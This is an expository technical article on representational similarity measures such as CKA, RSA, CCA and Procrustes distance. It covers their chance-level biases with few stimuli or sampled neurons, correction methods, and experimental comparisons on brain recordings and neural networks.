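| 100 | 0.50 | 1 | 0.75 |
| 1,000 | 0.09 | 0.10 | 0.27 |
| 10,000 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.08 |

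Once stimuli greatly outnumber neurons, doubling the number of stimuli halves the chance value of CKA and CCA, but halving the chance value of NBS requires four times as many stimuli.

The problem also affects related networks. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* gives an example in which the true CKA can be any number between 0 and 1, such as 0.25. With a fixed set of stimuli, the measured CKA still approaches 1 as the two layers become wider.

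### Chance level and the spectrum

Real activations are not independent random numbers, but researchers can find the chance level for their own data by shuffling. They reorder the rows of Y at random, which pairs each response with the wrong stimulus, and compute the score again. Averaging K_Y over all orderings leaves a multiple of the centering matrix C, namely C × tr K_Y/(M − 1). The average CKA after shuffling is therefore exactly

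√(PR(K_X) × PR(K_Y)) / (M − 1)

where PR is the participation ratio, the effective number of dimensions. The chance level depends on the number of neurons only through this quantity. Networks with steep spectra have a much lower chance level than random data of the same width.

Networks A and B from the first section both have a participation ratio of 1.47, so their chance level for CKA is 1.47/3, or 0.49. Their CKA of 0.47 is slightly below that, so it is no evidence that they have anything in common. Half of the possible orderings of the four pictures give a CKA at least that high, and one in six gives a CKA of 1.

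RSA with a Pearson or Spearman correlation averages exactly 0 after shuffling, because shuffling gives every pair of stimuli the same average distance and a constant contributes nothing to a correlation. Centered RSA lacks this advantage because it is the same as CKA.

### Debiased CKA

Nearly all of the inflation comes from the diagonals of the kernel matrices. The diagonal entries are squared lengths, so they are positive in both networks and their products add up even if the networks are unrelated. For the random data above, the diagonal contributes on average (M − 1)/M of the numerator, or 99% with 100 stimuli.

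Debiased CKA leaves the diagonal out and adjusts the centering to match. Set the diagonal of K to zero, and let rᵢ be the sum of row i and t the sum of the whole table. The new entries are

K̃ᵢⱼ = Kᵢⱼ − (rᵢ + rⱼ)/(M − 2) + t/((M − 1)(M − 2)) for i ≠ j, and K̃ᵢᵢ = 0

Debiased CKA is the cosine between the two resulting tables. Song and colleagues derived an unbiased estimate of its numerator in 2007, and Székely and Rizzo published this form of the centering in 2014. Kornblith and colleagues added the correction to CKA in an updated version of their paper. The score ranges from −1 to 1 and averages exactly 0 after shuffling. It requires at least four stimuli, because with three every entry of K̃ is 0. The numerator and the two terms under the square root in the denominator are each unbiased, but the score itself can still be biased.

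The equality with RSA survives this correction. The ordinary proof works because centering removes Kᵢᵢ + Kⱼⱼ from the squared distance, and the modified centering removes it too. Let s be the sum of all the Kᵢᵢ. In a table with entries Kᵢᵢ + Kⱼⱼ and a zero diagonal, row i sums to (M − 2)Kᵢᵢ + s, and the whole table sums to 2(M − 1)s. Putting these sums into the formula gives

Kᵢᵢ + Kⱼⱼ − (Kᵢᵢ + Kⱼⱼ + 2s/(M − 2)) + 2s/(M − 2) = 0

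The modified centering therefore turns a table of squared distances into −2K̃. The factors of −2 cancel in the cosine, so debiased CKA equals RSA with squared Euclidean distances, the same modified centering and a cosine. Adding a constant b to every squared distance between different stimuli has no effect (the case Kᵢᵢ = b/2), whereas ordinary centering does not fully remove the constant. For networks A and B, debiased CKA is −0.04, which equals the Pearson-based RSA score because every row of their RDMs has the same average.

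In *Correcting Biased Centered Kernel Alignment Measures in Biological and Artificial Neural Networks*, Murphy, Zylberberg and Fyshe (2024) tested the correction on brain data. They compared two image classifiers, ResNet18 and CORnet-S, with functional MRI responses to 720 images and magnetoencephalography (MEG) responses to 1,854 images. Each set of responses came from three people. They repeated each comparison after shuffling the brain responses and after replacing them with random numbers.

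Uncorrected CKA was high for random numbers. It was only slightly higher for the MRI data in the correct order than after shuffling, and shuffling made no difference for the MEG data. Debiased CKA was about 0 for random data, shuffled data and the MEG data in the correct order, and slightly positive for the MRI data in the correct order. Only the debiased scores reproduced an earlier finding that early visual areas resemble the lower layers of neural networks and later areas resemble the upper layers.

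The size of a brain region can also distort comparisons. The primary visual cortex had 997 voxels (the small volumes that MRI measures) on average, and the left fusiform face area had 112. If the voxels were independent, the CKA expected by chance with any layer would be about twice as high for the visual cortex as for the face area.

Murphy and colleagues noticed that shuffled brain data scored differently from random numbers, and suggested that uncorrected CKA responds partly to a general pattern of brain activity. The formula for the chance level offers a simpler explanation. Shuffling leaves the spectrum of the brain data unchanged, while substituting independent random numbers makes it much flatter and raises the chance level. Matching the random numbers to each voxel's mean and standard deviation did not change the results, which fits this explanation because the voxels were still independent.

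### Why Procrustes distance is harder to correct

The numerator of CKA is a sum of products, so one can drop the products that cause the bias. The Procrustes distance is determined by the nuclear norm ‖XᵀY‖∗, a sum of square roots of eigenvalues, which has no such terms to drop. Because the square root is steepest at 0, an eigenvalue that should be 0 but comes out as 0.0001 adds 0.01 to the nuclear norm. These errors cannot cancel, since singular values are never negative. In other words, the best rotation for a small sample of stimuli partly fits accidental correlations, which makes the networks look too close.

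Pospisil, Larsen and colleagues (2023) bounded this error in *Estimating Shape Distances on Neural Representations with Limited Samples*. They divide the squared Procrustes distance by the numbers of stimuli (M) and neurons (N), and assume that activations are limited in size. The error is then at most of order N/√M, ignoring logarithmic factors. They also construct unrelated networks for which the error is proportional to √(N/M), as in the table above. In both cases, halving the error takes four times as many stimuli. If the number of neurons doubles, keeping the upper bound constant takes four times as many stimuli, while keeping the error constant in the constructed networks takes only twice as many.

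Their alternative estimator avoids the square root. Let Σ be the true cross-covariance of the two networks and λ₁, λ₂, … the eigenvalues of ΣΣᵀ. The nuclear norm of Σ is the sum of √λᵢ. Unbiased estimates exist for the moments

W_p = Σᵢ λᵢᵖ, for p = 1, 2, 3, …

The first moment, W₁, is the squared Frobenius norm of Σ, which is the numerator of CKA. Pospisil and colleagues approximate √x by a polynomial γ₀ + γ₁x + γ₂x² + … and estimate the nuclear norm by combining the moments with the same coefficients. They choose the coefficients γ to minimize the worst-case squared bias plus the variance, and estimate the variance by resampling the stimuli.

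The user can limit the new estimator's bias, but a low limit increases the variance. It requires a close approximation to the square root, which puts more weight on the higher moments, and these are hard to estimate from a small sample. In simulations with a true similarity of 0.2, the estimator's bias stayed small even with few stimuli, but its estimates varied widely. Its 95% confidence intervals were conservative, missing the true value in only 2.3% of simulations.

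The trade-off was severe in recordings from the visual cortex of mice that saw 2,800 images twice. Pospisil and colleagues kept the 80 neurons with the clearest signals in each of seven recordings and compared groups of 40. When they compared two groups' responses to different images, where the true similarity is 0, the new estimator was correct and the standard one was too high. When they compared a group with itself on repeated presentations of the same images, where the true similarity is 1, the new estimator was further off than the standard one. The new estimator gave about 0.5 for different groups and the same 400 images, with confidence intervals from 0 to 1. Using all the images narrowed the intervals to between 0.25 and 0.75.

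The same paper also compared two large image classifiers, using enough images to find the true value. The bias of the standard estimator depended on how quickly the eigenvalues decayed. Unless the sample is large, a difference in Procrustes distance between two pairs of networks may therefore reflect their eigenvalue spectra rather than how well the networks match.

### Recording only some of the neurons

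Neuroscientists often keep the stimuli fixed and treat the recorded neurons as a sample from a larger population. Kang and colleagues show that CKA and CCA are then too low instead of too high. For CKA, the reason is that the kernel matrix computed from the sample equals the population's kernel matrix on average, so the numerator has the correct average. Sampling error increases the Frobenius norm in the denominator. If the sampled neurons are random Gaussian mixtures of the whole population, as the analysis assumes, and the other network is fully known, then

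measured CKA ≈ true CKA / √(1 + (PR + 1)/N)

where PR is the participation ratio of the whole population's kernel matrix. With 200 stimuli and eigenvalues proportional to i^(−1.2), a spectrum used in one of their simulations, PR is about 11. A sample of 20 neurons then has a CKA of only about 0.79 with its own population.

The same CKA value can be too high or too low, depending on whether the stimuli or the neurons are the sample. In the earlier example of two unrelated networks with 1,000 random neurons each and 100 stimuli, CKA is 0.91. If the stimuli are a sample from an unlimited set, the true value is 0, so 0.91 is far too high. If these 100 stimuli are the only ones of interest and the neurons are the sample, both kernel matrices approach a multiple of C as the number of neurons grows, so the true value is 1 and 0.91 is too low. Debiased CKA corrects only the overestimate.

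Kang and colleagues explain the low scores through the principal components. In a small sample of neurons, the patterns of the large components remain close to those of the population, but the small components mix with one another until their patterns carry almost no information about the originals. Their correction has three steps:

1. Assume that the population's eigenvalues follow a power law, and find the exponent that best explains the eigenvalues of the sample.
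2. Use random matrix theory to calculate Q, the matrix of expected overlaps between the sample's components and the population's.
3. Find overlaps between the population and the other network, all between 0 and 1, that best reproduce the measured overlaps after multiplication by Q.

The method recovers only the first few components reliably, but CKA and the paper's ten-component version of CCA depend most on these. The predicted overlaps between sample and population components matched those in ResNet18 activations for CIFAR-10 images. In simulations with identical populations, the corrected scores were close to the true value of 1 even with about 20 neurons.

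Sampling can also reverse the ranking of two models. In a simulated example with 200 stimuli and 30 neurons, one model shared mainly the three largest components with a brain area, and the other shared mainly the next three. The second model had the higher CCA with the whole population, but the first had the higher CCA with the sample.

For real data, Kang and colleagues compared 20 of 103 neurons recorded in V2, an early visual area of the primate brain, with a range of models. The corrected scores were consistently higher than the measured ones, and some models with low measured scores moved up in the ranking. These results can't confirm that the corrected scores are accurate, because nobody knows the true value for the whole of V2. The method also assumes that averaging over repeated presentations has removed most of the measurement noise.

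### Measurement noise

Noise makes estimated squared distances too large because squaring a noisy difference multiplies the noise by itself. Diedrichsen and colleagues avoid this with cross-validation. Suppose each run of an experiment includes every stimulus, and δₘ is the difference between the responses to two stimuli in run m. The cross-validated squared distance is the average of δₘᵀδₙ over all pairs of different runs, divided by the number of recording channels. Noise in different runs is independent, so the estimate is correct on average, though it can be negative.

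The correction multiplies the part of the variance that comes from noise alone by R/(R − 1), which doubles it when there are two runs. Whether the correction is worth this added variance depends on the noise. If every distance has the same bias, Pearson correlation is enough. But stimuli that always follow one another can have correlated noise, which makes the distance between them look smaller. In simulations of pure noise with a correlation of 0.15 between neighboring stimuli, one of two equally wrong models had the higher Pearson correlation about 77% of the time. With cross-validated distances and cosine similarity, each model scored higher half of the time.

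The distances in an RDM also have related errors. Noise in the response to the elephant affects the distances from the elephant to the mouse, the truck and the bicycle together. If the noise is independent and equal for all stimuli, and the true distances are 0, two distances with a stimulus in common have a correlation of 0.25. The average distance is then the least reliable feature of an RDM, with M times the variance of most other patterns of distances. Whitening the RDM divides each pattern's contribution to the score by its variance. (This differs from whitening activations, which turns CKA into CCA.)

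Networks A and B show the effect. Every stimulus in their RDMs has the same average distance to the others, so the RDMs consist of just two parts, the overall average and the remaining differences. Several scores from earlier sections differ only in how much weight the average gets:

| Score | Weight of the average | A and B |
|---|---|---|
| Plain cosine between RDMs | 1 | 0.79 |
| Cosine between whitened RDMs | 1/4 | 0.47 |
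| Pearson correlation | 0 | −0.04 |

Diedrichsen and colleagues prove that the whitened score equals CKA for any two RDMs of ordinary squared distances, as long as the whitening assumes independent and equal noise. Each distance is a sum of entries of the centered kernel matrix, and distances with a stimulus in common share some of these entries. The two measures are equal because whitening corrects for this overlap.

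They recommend a score that combines whitening with cross-validation, the whitened unbiased cosine (WUC). When the noise is independent and equal, WUC is the CKA formula applied to a kernel matrix computed only from products of different runs. It can also account for unequal or correlated noise if the user knows the noise covariance. In simulations based on three published brain-imaging experiments, with 5 to 92 conditions, whitening made it easier to identify the correct model. The results were often close to those of a likelihood-ratio test, the best possible method for these simulations.

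WUC corrects for noise by leaving out products of a run with itself, while debiased CKA corrects the inflation that occurs with few stimuli by leaving out products of a stimulus with itself. WUC keeps the diagonal of the kernel matrix, and WUC values are often close to 1 for most models. Diedrichsen and colleagues therefore suggest comparing each model with a baseline in which all stimuli are equally far apart.

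### Null calibration and the convergence of large models

Debiased CKA needs its own derivation, and most measures have no such formula. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* proposes a correction based on shuffling that works for any score. It shuffles the stimuli of one network a few hundred times and finds a threshold τ that unrelated networks would exceed at most 5% of the time. The calibrated score is

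(score − τ) / (maximum score − τ), or 0 if the score is below τ

A perfect match still scores 1. In simulations, calibrated CKA closely matched debiased CKA.

The method also corrects for searching through layers. Researchers often compare every layer of one model with every layer of another and report the best match. The more pairs they try, the higher the best match will be by chance, so deeper models look more similar. To correct for this, the method repeatedly applies the same shuffle to all layers, records the best match each time, and sets the threshold from these best matches.

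Two formulas that are equal on every table remain equal after calibration if both use the same shuffles. A fixed conversion, such as taking the angle instead of its cosine, preserves a result's statistical significance but can change the size of the calibrated score. How far the measured similarity exceeds chance therefore depends partly on which form of the measure one calibrates.

The paper applied the method to the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, which Huh and colleagues proposed in 2024. The hypothesis is that neural networks represent the world in increasingly similar ways as they grow, even if some learn from images and others from text. The test used 1,024 images with captions and 204 pairs of a vision model and a language model. For each measure, the table gives the correlation between a language model's capability and its best match with any vision model.

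| Measure | Before calibration | After calibration |
|---|---|---|
| Linear CKA | 0.86 | 0.45 |
| CKA with a Gaussian kernel | 0.83 | 0.35 |
| Debiased CKA | 0.65 | −0.01 |
| Procrustes similarity | 0.89 | 0.39 |
| Mutual nearest neighbors | 0.85 | 0.84 |
| CKA restricted to nearest neighbors | 0.87 | 0.87 |

The mutual-neighbor score is the average share of a stimulus's ten nearest neighbors in one network that are also among its ten nearest in the other. Its chance level is 10/1,023, or about 0.01, regardless of the networks' width. Calibration barely changes the trends in this score and the other neighbor-based scores, but it considerably weakens those in CKA and Procrustes similarity. Debiased CKA probably had a trend before calibration because it corrects for width but not for the search through layers.

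The paper concludes that apparent convergence in global structure largely disappears, and that networks converge only in which stimuli are close neighbors. It calls this the Aristotelian Representation Hypothesis. The evidence against global convergence is weaker than the evidence for local convergence, since correlations of 0.35 to 0.45 remain for three global measures. CKA was also significantly above chance for all 204 pairs, so vision and language models share some global structure, though it is unclear whether the amount grows with capability.

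The choice of models affects these numbers too. The paper also reports the RV coefficient, which is identical to linear CKA, but for only 48 of the pairs, to save time. On those pairs the correlation fell from 0.92 to 0.31, compared with 0.86 to 0.45 in the linear CKA results. The Procrustes similarity result comes from the same 48 pairs, so it is fairer to compare it with the RV result, which was similar.

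Shuffling is valid only if the stimuli are interchangeable when the networks are unrelated. Frames from the same video, for example, resemble one another in both networks whatever the networks have learned. Researchers with such data need to use only shuffles that preserve the groups of related stimuli.

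## Whether the predicted agreements and disagreements appear in experiments

When one measure is a fixed function of another, an experiment can only confirm the formula or show that the software computes something else. Predictions based on how measures weight principal components are less certain, because they also depend on the spectra of real networks. Some practical questions, such as which measure best separates one kind of network from another, cannot be answered from the formulas.

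### Optimizing random data toward brain recordings

CKA should approach 1 once two networks share their largest principal components, while Procrustes distance should stay well above 0 until the smaller ones match too. Cloos, Li and colleagues tested this in *Differentiable Optimization of Similarity Scores Between Models and Brains* (2024). They filled a matrix Y with random Gaussian numbers, then used an optimizer to adjust its entries and make Y more similar to a matrix X of neural recordings. At each similarity score, they checked how well linear regression from Y predicted each principal component of X. The recordings came from five experiments on monkeys and covered prefrontal, motor and visual areas.

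The optimized data captured the component with the largest variance first. When they maximized Procrustes similarity, the smaller components appeared at much lower scores than when they maximized CKA. The paper plots these scores as curves, but a case with two components shows how large the difference should be. Suppose the second component of X has r times the variance of the first, and Y matches the first perfectly but lacks the second. Then

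R²(X from Y) = 1/(1 + r),  CKA = 1/√(1 + r²),  NBS = 1/√(1 + r)

Cloos and colleagues converted the angle behind NBS (the Riemannian shape distance) to a score that falls from 1 at 0 degrees to 0 at 90 degrees, and did the same for CKA. For a Y without the second component, the scores are:

| r | R² | CKA | Angular CKA | NBS | Angular Procrustes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.71 | 0.50 | 0.71 | 0.50 |
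| 0.25 | 0.80 | 0.97 | 0.84 | 0.89 | 0.70 |
| 0.1 | 0.91 | 0.995 | 0.94 | 0.95 | 0.81 |
| 0.01 | 0.99 | 0.99995 | 0.99 | 0.995 | 0.94 |

When the second component has a tenth of the first's variance (r = 0.1), adding it raises CKA by only 0.005 but angular Procrustes by 0.19. The experiments with two-dimensional artificial data fit this pattern. When the variances were equal, Y captured both components at similar scores under all the measures. As the second component shrank, CKA and linear regression reached high scores without Y capturing it, whereas Procrustes similarity still required Y to capture it fairly early.

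Part of the difference comes only from the scale. Cloos and colleagues report that angular CKA is more sensitive to small components than CKA. However, the gradients of the two scores point in the same direction, and the Adam optimizer they used largely ignores gradient length. Y should therefore follow nearly the same path in both cases, and the small component appears at a lower score because converting to an angle changes the scale. Comparing scores on the same scale, such as CKA with NBS or angular CKA with angular Procrustes, isolates the effect of the formulas.

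Another experiment makes that comparison directly. Cloos and colleagues replaced a single principal component of a recording with random noise of the same variance, then compared the altered data with the original. If the noise does not overlap with the other components, the scores are

CKA ≈ 1 − λₖ² / Σλᵢ²  and  NBS ≈ 1 − λₖ / Σλᵢ

where λₖ is the eigenvalue of the replaced component. The measured scores closely matched these formulas in all five data sets. To see the size of the effect, take 100 components with eigenvalues proportional to 1/i. Replacing the largest lowers CKA to 0.39 and NBS to 0.81, while replacing the tenth lowers CKA only to 0.994 and NBS to 0.98. CKA is thus more sensitive than NBS to the largest component and less sensitive to small ones, as the mathematics predicts.

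Cloos and colleagues also replaced the recordings with random Gaussian data that had the same variance along each component. The optimized data then captured the components at nearly the same scores as before. This surprised them, but it also follows from the formulas. Multiplying X and Y on the left by the same rotation changes neither CKA nor NBS, and random Gaussian starting data have the same distribution after any rotation. With plain gradient descent, the typical course of the optimization can therefore depend on X only through its spectrum. Adam rescales the gradient entry by entry, so the argument holds only approximately for Adam.

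An earlier study by Ding and colleagues (2021) had similar results. They removed principal components from the activations of trained networks and compared the changes in similarity scores with changes in decoder accuracy. According to Cloos and colleagues, CKA responded mainly to the top components, and Procrustes distance was more robust. Davari and colleagues (2022) raised further questions about CKA's reliability.

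### High scores without the task information

In two of the experiments, monkeys saw colored moving dots and had to judge either the color or the motion, depending on a cue. Cloos and colleagues trained decoders to recover the cue from the optimized data, and found the similarity score at which the decoders did about as well as on the real recordings. For the prefrontal recordings, this score ranged from below 0.5 to almost 1, depending on the measure. It also varied between brain areas for the same measure. An angular Procrustes score above 0.5 was enough for the prefrontal recordings, but recordings from the frontal eye field, an area involved in eye movements, required more than 0.8.

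In the frontal eye field data, CKA and ordinary linear regression scores came close to 1 while the cue was still harder to decode from the synthetic data than from the real recordings. The mathematics allows this because CKA can be high even when small components are missing. Whether those components carry information about the task depends on the recordings. Cloos and colleagues checked this separately by decoding from only the largest components, and found that several were necessary.

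For ordinary regression, the size of the data is another possible explanation. The frontal eye field data have 278 columns and 462 rows (42 conditions at 11 time points). A random Y of this size predicts about 278/461 of the variance of X, an R² of 0.60, so a high R² on the data used for the fit is weak evidence of similarity. Cross-validation and a ridge penalty did not fully solve the problem, as the score still approached 1 at some penalties without the task information.

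The task variables were instead easier to decode from some optimized data sets than from the recordings they were optimized to resemble. Cloos and colleagues suspected that the optimization had removed noise. Removing low-variance components from the recordings improved decoding slightly, but not enough to explain the difference, which can't be explained by the formulas either.

They also optimized Y toward chosen combinations of two scores, to see which combinations are possible for a given X. For the frontal eye field data, a high angular Procrustes score always came with a high CKA, but a high CKA could come with a wide range of Procrustes scores. This one-way relationship can't be general, because the previous examples include a pair with an NBS of 0.91 and a CKA of 0.01. It does hold when X has few effective dimensions. The inequalities used earlier to compare Procrustes and decoding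 distances also give

CKA ≥ √(1 − 2 PR_X sin²θ)

where θ is the Riemannian shape distance and PR_X the participation ratio of K_X. An angular Procrustes score of 0.9 means that θ is 9 degrees. CKA must then be at least 0.95 if PR_X is 2, and at least 0.71 if it is 10. Above about 20, the bound guarantees nothing.

A high Procrustes score also came with a high R² for ordinary regression. This holds for any data, because the regression map can include a rotation and a change of scale, so R² is at least NBS². At an angular Procrustes score of 0.9, NBS² is 0.98. The R² from regression with cross-validation and a penalty could take almost any value whatever the Procrustes score, because the inequality applies only to the best fit on the same data.

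Cloos and colleagues also compared the same two sets of recordings with recurrent networks trained on simplified versions of the task. The networks had three architectures and three activation functions. Their ranking depended on the measure, and so did whether they were more similar to the recordings than two baselines were. One baseline compared separate groups of neurons from the same recording. The other kept only the response at each time point, averaged across conditions. Such reversals are mathematically possible, but predicting them would require the spectra and overlaps of each network.

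### Direct tests of RSA against CKA

The same optimization is a strict test of whether RSA equals CKA, because it searches for data on which the two scores differ. Cloos and colleagues found no such data when they centered the RDMs before taking the cosine, as Williams's proof requires. They describe the distances as Euclidean, although exact equality with linear CKA requires squared Euclidean distances.

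Without centering, the two scores were mostly independent. Comparing the uncentered RDMs by correlation instead of cosine did not change this. Two versions of RSA that differed only in whether they used correlation or cosine for this comparison were also not equivalent.

Optimized data are extreme cases, and the scores may be closer on real recordings. The correlation of 0.91 between CKA and Pearson-based RSA cited earlier comes from *Shared representations in brains and models reveal a two-route cortical organization*, which used brain scans of eight people who viewed thousands of natural scenes. The study divided the cortex into 180 regions and built an RDM for each, with 1 minus the Pearson correlation as the distance. It then correlated each person's RDMs with those of the other participants and of 37 vision and language models. Repeating the main analyses with CKA, and with Spearman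 correlation, gave consistent results.

The correlation of 0.91 is consistent with the mathematics, but no formula gives this value. Unlike linear CKA, the RSA used here rescales each response and does not center the RDM. The brain regions vary greatly in how reliable their signals are, and similarity between people was higher in the more reliable regions. If noise lowers two measures, they will rise and fall together across such regions. The correlation is therefore stronger evidence that the two measures produce similar maps of the brain than that they would rank similar models in the same order.

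### The ReSi benchmark

*ReSi* (Klabunde, Wald and colleagues, 2024) compares 24 measures on networks that process graphs, language and images. It uses 14 architectures, seven data sets and six tests, and each test is based on a different assumption about which networks should be similar.

Two of the tests use the networks' predictions. Klabunde and colleagues trained ten copies of each network from different random starting points and checked whether pairs with a low similarity score also differed more in accuracy, or in their outputs for individual inputs. In three further tests, they trained groups of networks under different conditions:

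- with partly or fully randomized labels,
- on data with artificial shortcuts that reveal the label, such as an added feature that matches the correct class,
- with different amounts of data augmentation, which alters the training inputs without changing their labels.

A measure does well on these tests if it rates networks from the same group as more similar than networks from different groups. The last test instead compares layers of a single network, and a measure does well if similarity falls as the layers get farther apart.

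No measure did best overall. CKA ranked first for language, eighth for vision and eleventh for graphs. Procrustes distance on activations of equal norm always ranked in the top half, which partly supports Ding and colleagues' good results for it. Jaccard similarity did best for vision. It compares each stimulus's ten nearest neighbors in the two networks, and few researchers use it for this purpose. RSA and SVCCA did not stand out.

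Klabunde and colleagues report detailed results for one network in each field: GraphSAGE for graphs, BERT for language and ResNet18 for vision. Each measure has 18 results, which depend only on how it orders the pairs. The next table shows the average absolute difference between the results of two measures and how those measures are mathematically related.

| Measures | Relationship | Average difference |
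|---|---|---|
| Riemannian shape distance and scaled Procrustes distance | fixed conversion | 0.00 |
| Linear CKA and distance correlation | both are centered RSA, with different distances | 0.06 |
| Eigenspace overlap score and GULP with λ = 0 | fixed conversion at equal width | 0.07 |
| Linear CKA and scaled Procrustes distance | loose inequalities | 0.10 |
| Linear CKA and RSA (Pearson, then Spearman) | no equality | 0.10 |
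| Procrustes distance with and without scaling | differ in normalization | 0.16 |
| Linear CKA and linear regression | same overlaps, different weights | 0.17 |
| Linear CKA and PWCCA | different weights | 0.27 |

The prediction in the first row is exact, and the 18 results are identical to two decimal places. When both matrices have norm 1, the squared Procrustes distance is 2 − 2 cos θ, so the two distances rank every set of pairs the same way.

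The eigenspace overlap score in the third row is the sum of all the overlaps oᵢⱼ divided by the width of the wider network. With λ = 0, the squared GULP distance is the sum of the two widths minus twice the sum of the overlaps. At equal width, each score therefore determines the other, apart from possible differences in centering and rounding. Their results differ by only 0.02 on average in the tests that compare the same layer of different networks, and nearly all the remaining difference comes from the tests that compare layers. ResNet18 has layers of different widths, so the conversion between the scores depends on which layers are compared, and the results are 0.88 and 0.53. But the results also differ for BERT, at 0.92 and 0.45, even though all its layers have the same width. This may be because whitening is numerically unstable when some components have almost no variance.

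RSA was as far from CKA as Procrustes distance was. In the test with randomized labels, CKA separated the ResNet18 groups perfectly (1.00), while RSA scored 0.75 and Procrustes distance 0.72. The equality with CKA doesn't hold for the original form of RSA, which the benchmark uses. Distance correlation, which is a centered RSA score, stayed closer to CKA. These averages are only a rough guide, since two measures can get the same result on a test without giving similar scores to individual pairs.

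Removing the scaling step from Procrustes distance changed the results more than switching from Procrustes distance to CKA. For BERT networks with randomized labels, the unscaled distance separated the groups well (0.86), while the scaled distance scored 0.49. The overall size of the activations apparently depended on how much the networks had to memorize. The formulas predict that only the unscaled distance can detect such a difference, but not that training would produce it.

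PWCCA had the lowest agreement with CKA. For BERT, higher PWCCA similarity even went with larger differences in the outputs. Its correlation was −0.32, where positive values are correct, while CKA scored 0.48. The number of stimuli is a more likely cause than CCA's invariance to linear maps, because SVCCA is also based on CCA and scored 0.47 on the same test. The stimuli are sentences from a validation set of 872, and BERT has 768 neurons per layer, so the mean squared CCA of two unrelated layers would be about 0.88. SVCCA drops the small components first, which lowers this chance level.

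The benchmark's ten networks give only 45 pairs, and each network is in nine of them. Correlations of about 0.3 are therefore less certain than the usual significance test suggests, because it assumes the pairs are independent. Klabunde and colleagues also acknowledge that they cannot fully control what the networks learn. Two networks with the same behavior may represent their inputs differently, and the benchmark would give a lower score to a measure that detects this difference.

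### Telling model families and brain regions apart

Wu, Saha and colleagues (2026), in *Comparing and Integrating Different Notions of Representational Correspondence in Neural Systems*, defined the correct answer differently. They sorted 35 vision models trained on ImageNet-1k into families by architecture and training method. A measure did well if it rated models in the same family as more similar than models in different families. They expressed this as d′, the average similarity within families minus the average similarity between families, divided by the typical standard deviation.

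| Measure | d′ |
|---|---|
| RSA | 3.95 |
| Linear CKA | 3.91 |
| Soft matching | 3.59 |
| Procrustes alignment | 2.96 |
| Linear regression | 2.09 |
| PWCCA | 1.55 |
| SVCCA | 1.02 |

Soft matching assigns neurons in one network to neurons in the other and can split a neuron among several partners. Among the measures that fit a map, d′ fell as the maps became more flexible, from matching neurons to rotations to arbitrary linear maps. Wu and colleagues conclude that the stricter maps preserve features specific to a family.

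The mathematics only partly supports this explanation. A more flexible map can't lower any pair's score on the data used for the fit, but d′ depends on how much it raises scores within families compared with those between them, and on how much the scores vary. Flexibility also can't explain why CKA did better than Procrustes alignment, because rotations leave both unchanged. That gap must come from how the scores weight the components or from how Wu and colleagues computed them. Their Procrustes score is the average correlation of individual neurons after the rotation, measured on stimuli left out of the fit. Unlike NBS, it weights all neurons equally, regardless of their variance.

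Wu and colleagues cite Williams's proof that RSA and CKA are equivalent, but the proof doesn't cover their version of RSA, which uses correlation distance and Pearson correlation. The nearly equal values they found for RSA and CKA therefore don't directly confirm the equivalence. Their comparison of the complete tables of scores for all pairs of models is a better test. In it, RSA, CKA and soft matching agreed strongly, while the two CCA measures agreed with each other but less with the rest. The formulas suggest that RSA and CKA should agree, and that the two CCA measures should too. They give no reason to expect soft matching to agree with RSA and CKA, because soft matching depends on the tuning of single neurons.

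The results were similar for brain scans. Wu and colleagues used the responses of four people to 1,000 images in ten visual regions, and tested whether each measure rated the same region in different people as more similar than different regions. RSA, CKA and soft matching again did better than the more flexible maps. Wu and colleagues left out the CCA measures because the large number of voxels had inflated their scores, as the chance formula predicts when the width approaches the number of stimuli.

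The family test favors measures that are sensitive to geometry. If networks of different architectures encode the same linearly readable information, a measure of that information should score them as similar, but this counts as a failure in the test. Wu and colleagues leave open whether regression and CCA separate the families weakly because these measures are flawed or because the families are really similar.

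They also combined all the measures using similarity network fusion, which strengthens links that several measures have in common. d′ rose to 12.42 for the models and 21.45 for the brain regions. They take this as evidence that the measures complement each other. Some of the increase could come from the fusion method, because it repeatedly strengthens links between close neighbors and so sharpens any clusters already present. In the fused data, self-supervised models of different architectures formed one cluster, which shows how much the grouping counted as correct depends on whether one sorts models by architecture or by training.

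Soni and colleagues (2024) had already concluded that the choice of measure strongly affects which artificial networks appear most similar to the brain. Klabunde and colleagues cite that paper's call for common standards and add that researchers often choose a measure without explaining why.

### The same kernel matrix with different neurons

In *Decoding Alignment without Encoding Alignment*, Bertram, Dyballa and colleagues (2026) criticize the measures that neuroscientists use most. RSA, CKA and Procrustes distance compare how populations of neurons arrange the stimuli. Bertram and colleagues argue that two populations can match in this arrangement even if their individual neurons respond quite differently.

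In one experiment, small convolutional networks were trained to recognize handwritten digits. Half of them were also trained to make neurons with the same preferred digit respond more alike. Neurons in the ordinary networks responded to several digits to varying degrees, while those in the modified networks formed distinct groups, each specialized for one digit. Both kinds of network classified about 98.5% of the digits correctly. The table gives the average similarity to ordinary networks over 20 training runs of each kind.

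| Measure | Ordinary networks | Modified networks |
|---|---|---|
| RSA | 0.958 | 0.961 |
| CKA | 0.976 | 0.976 |
| Procrustes R² | 0.950 | 0.941 |
| Gromov–Wasserstein similarity of neurons | 0.958 | 0.502 |

The last measure treats each neuron as a point whose position depends on its responses and compares the distances between neurons in one network with those in the other. Of the four measures, only this one differed significantly.

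This blind spot follows from the invariance to rotation. For example, rotating the activations of network A by 45 degrees gives two neurons that each respond to a mixture of its two features. The distance between the two neurons' response patterns falls from 4.5 to 2.8, but the kernel matrix stays the same, so RSA with Euclidean distances, CKA and Procrustes distance don't change. Such pairs must therefore exist mathematically, and the experiment shows that training can produce them, or something close to them, with almost no loss of accuracy.

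Rotation may not be the only reason for the high scores. Networks that separate ten digits probably have a few dominant components related to the classes, and CKA would be high whenever these match. Procrustes distance is more sensitive to the small components. Its slightly lower value for the modified networks would be consistent with some additional difference in those components, but the gap was not significant.

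The two kinds of network also behaved differently on images outside the original set. On strongly blurred images, the ordinary networks averaged 31.8% accuracy and the modified ones 28.2%. Measures computed from responses to the sharp images need not reflect this difference, because the kernel matrix for those images contains no information about other stimuli.

Bertram and colleagues found similar results in recordings from the retina and visual cortex of mice. They selected some groups of neurons that covered the full range of response types and others that came from only a few local clusters, then compared each group with the whole population. RSA, CKA and related scores were close to their maximum for both kinds of group in nearly all the data sets, but the accuracy of a nearest-neighbor classifier could be much lower for the clustered groups, falling from 0.80 to 0.20 in one data set.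 A random 5% of the neurons was enough for high RSA and CKA scores. The sampling formula of Kang and colleagues predicts these high scores for random groups whenever the number of neurons is much larger than the participation ratio, but it does not apply to the clustered groups.

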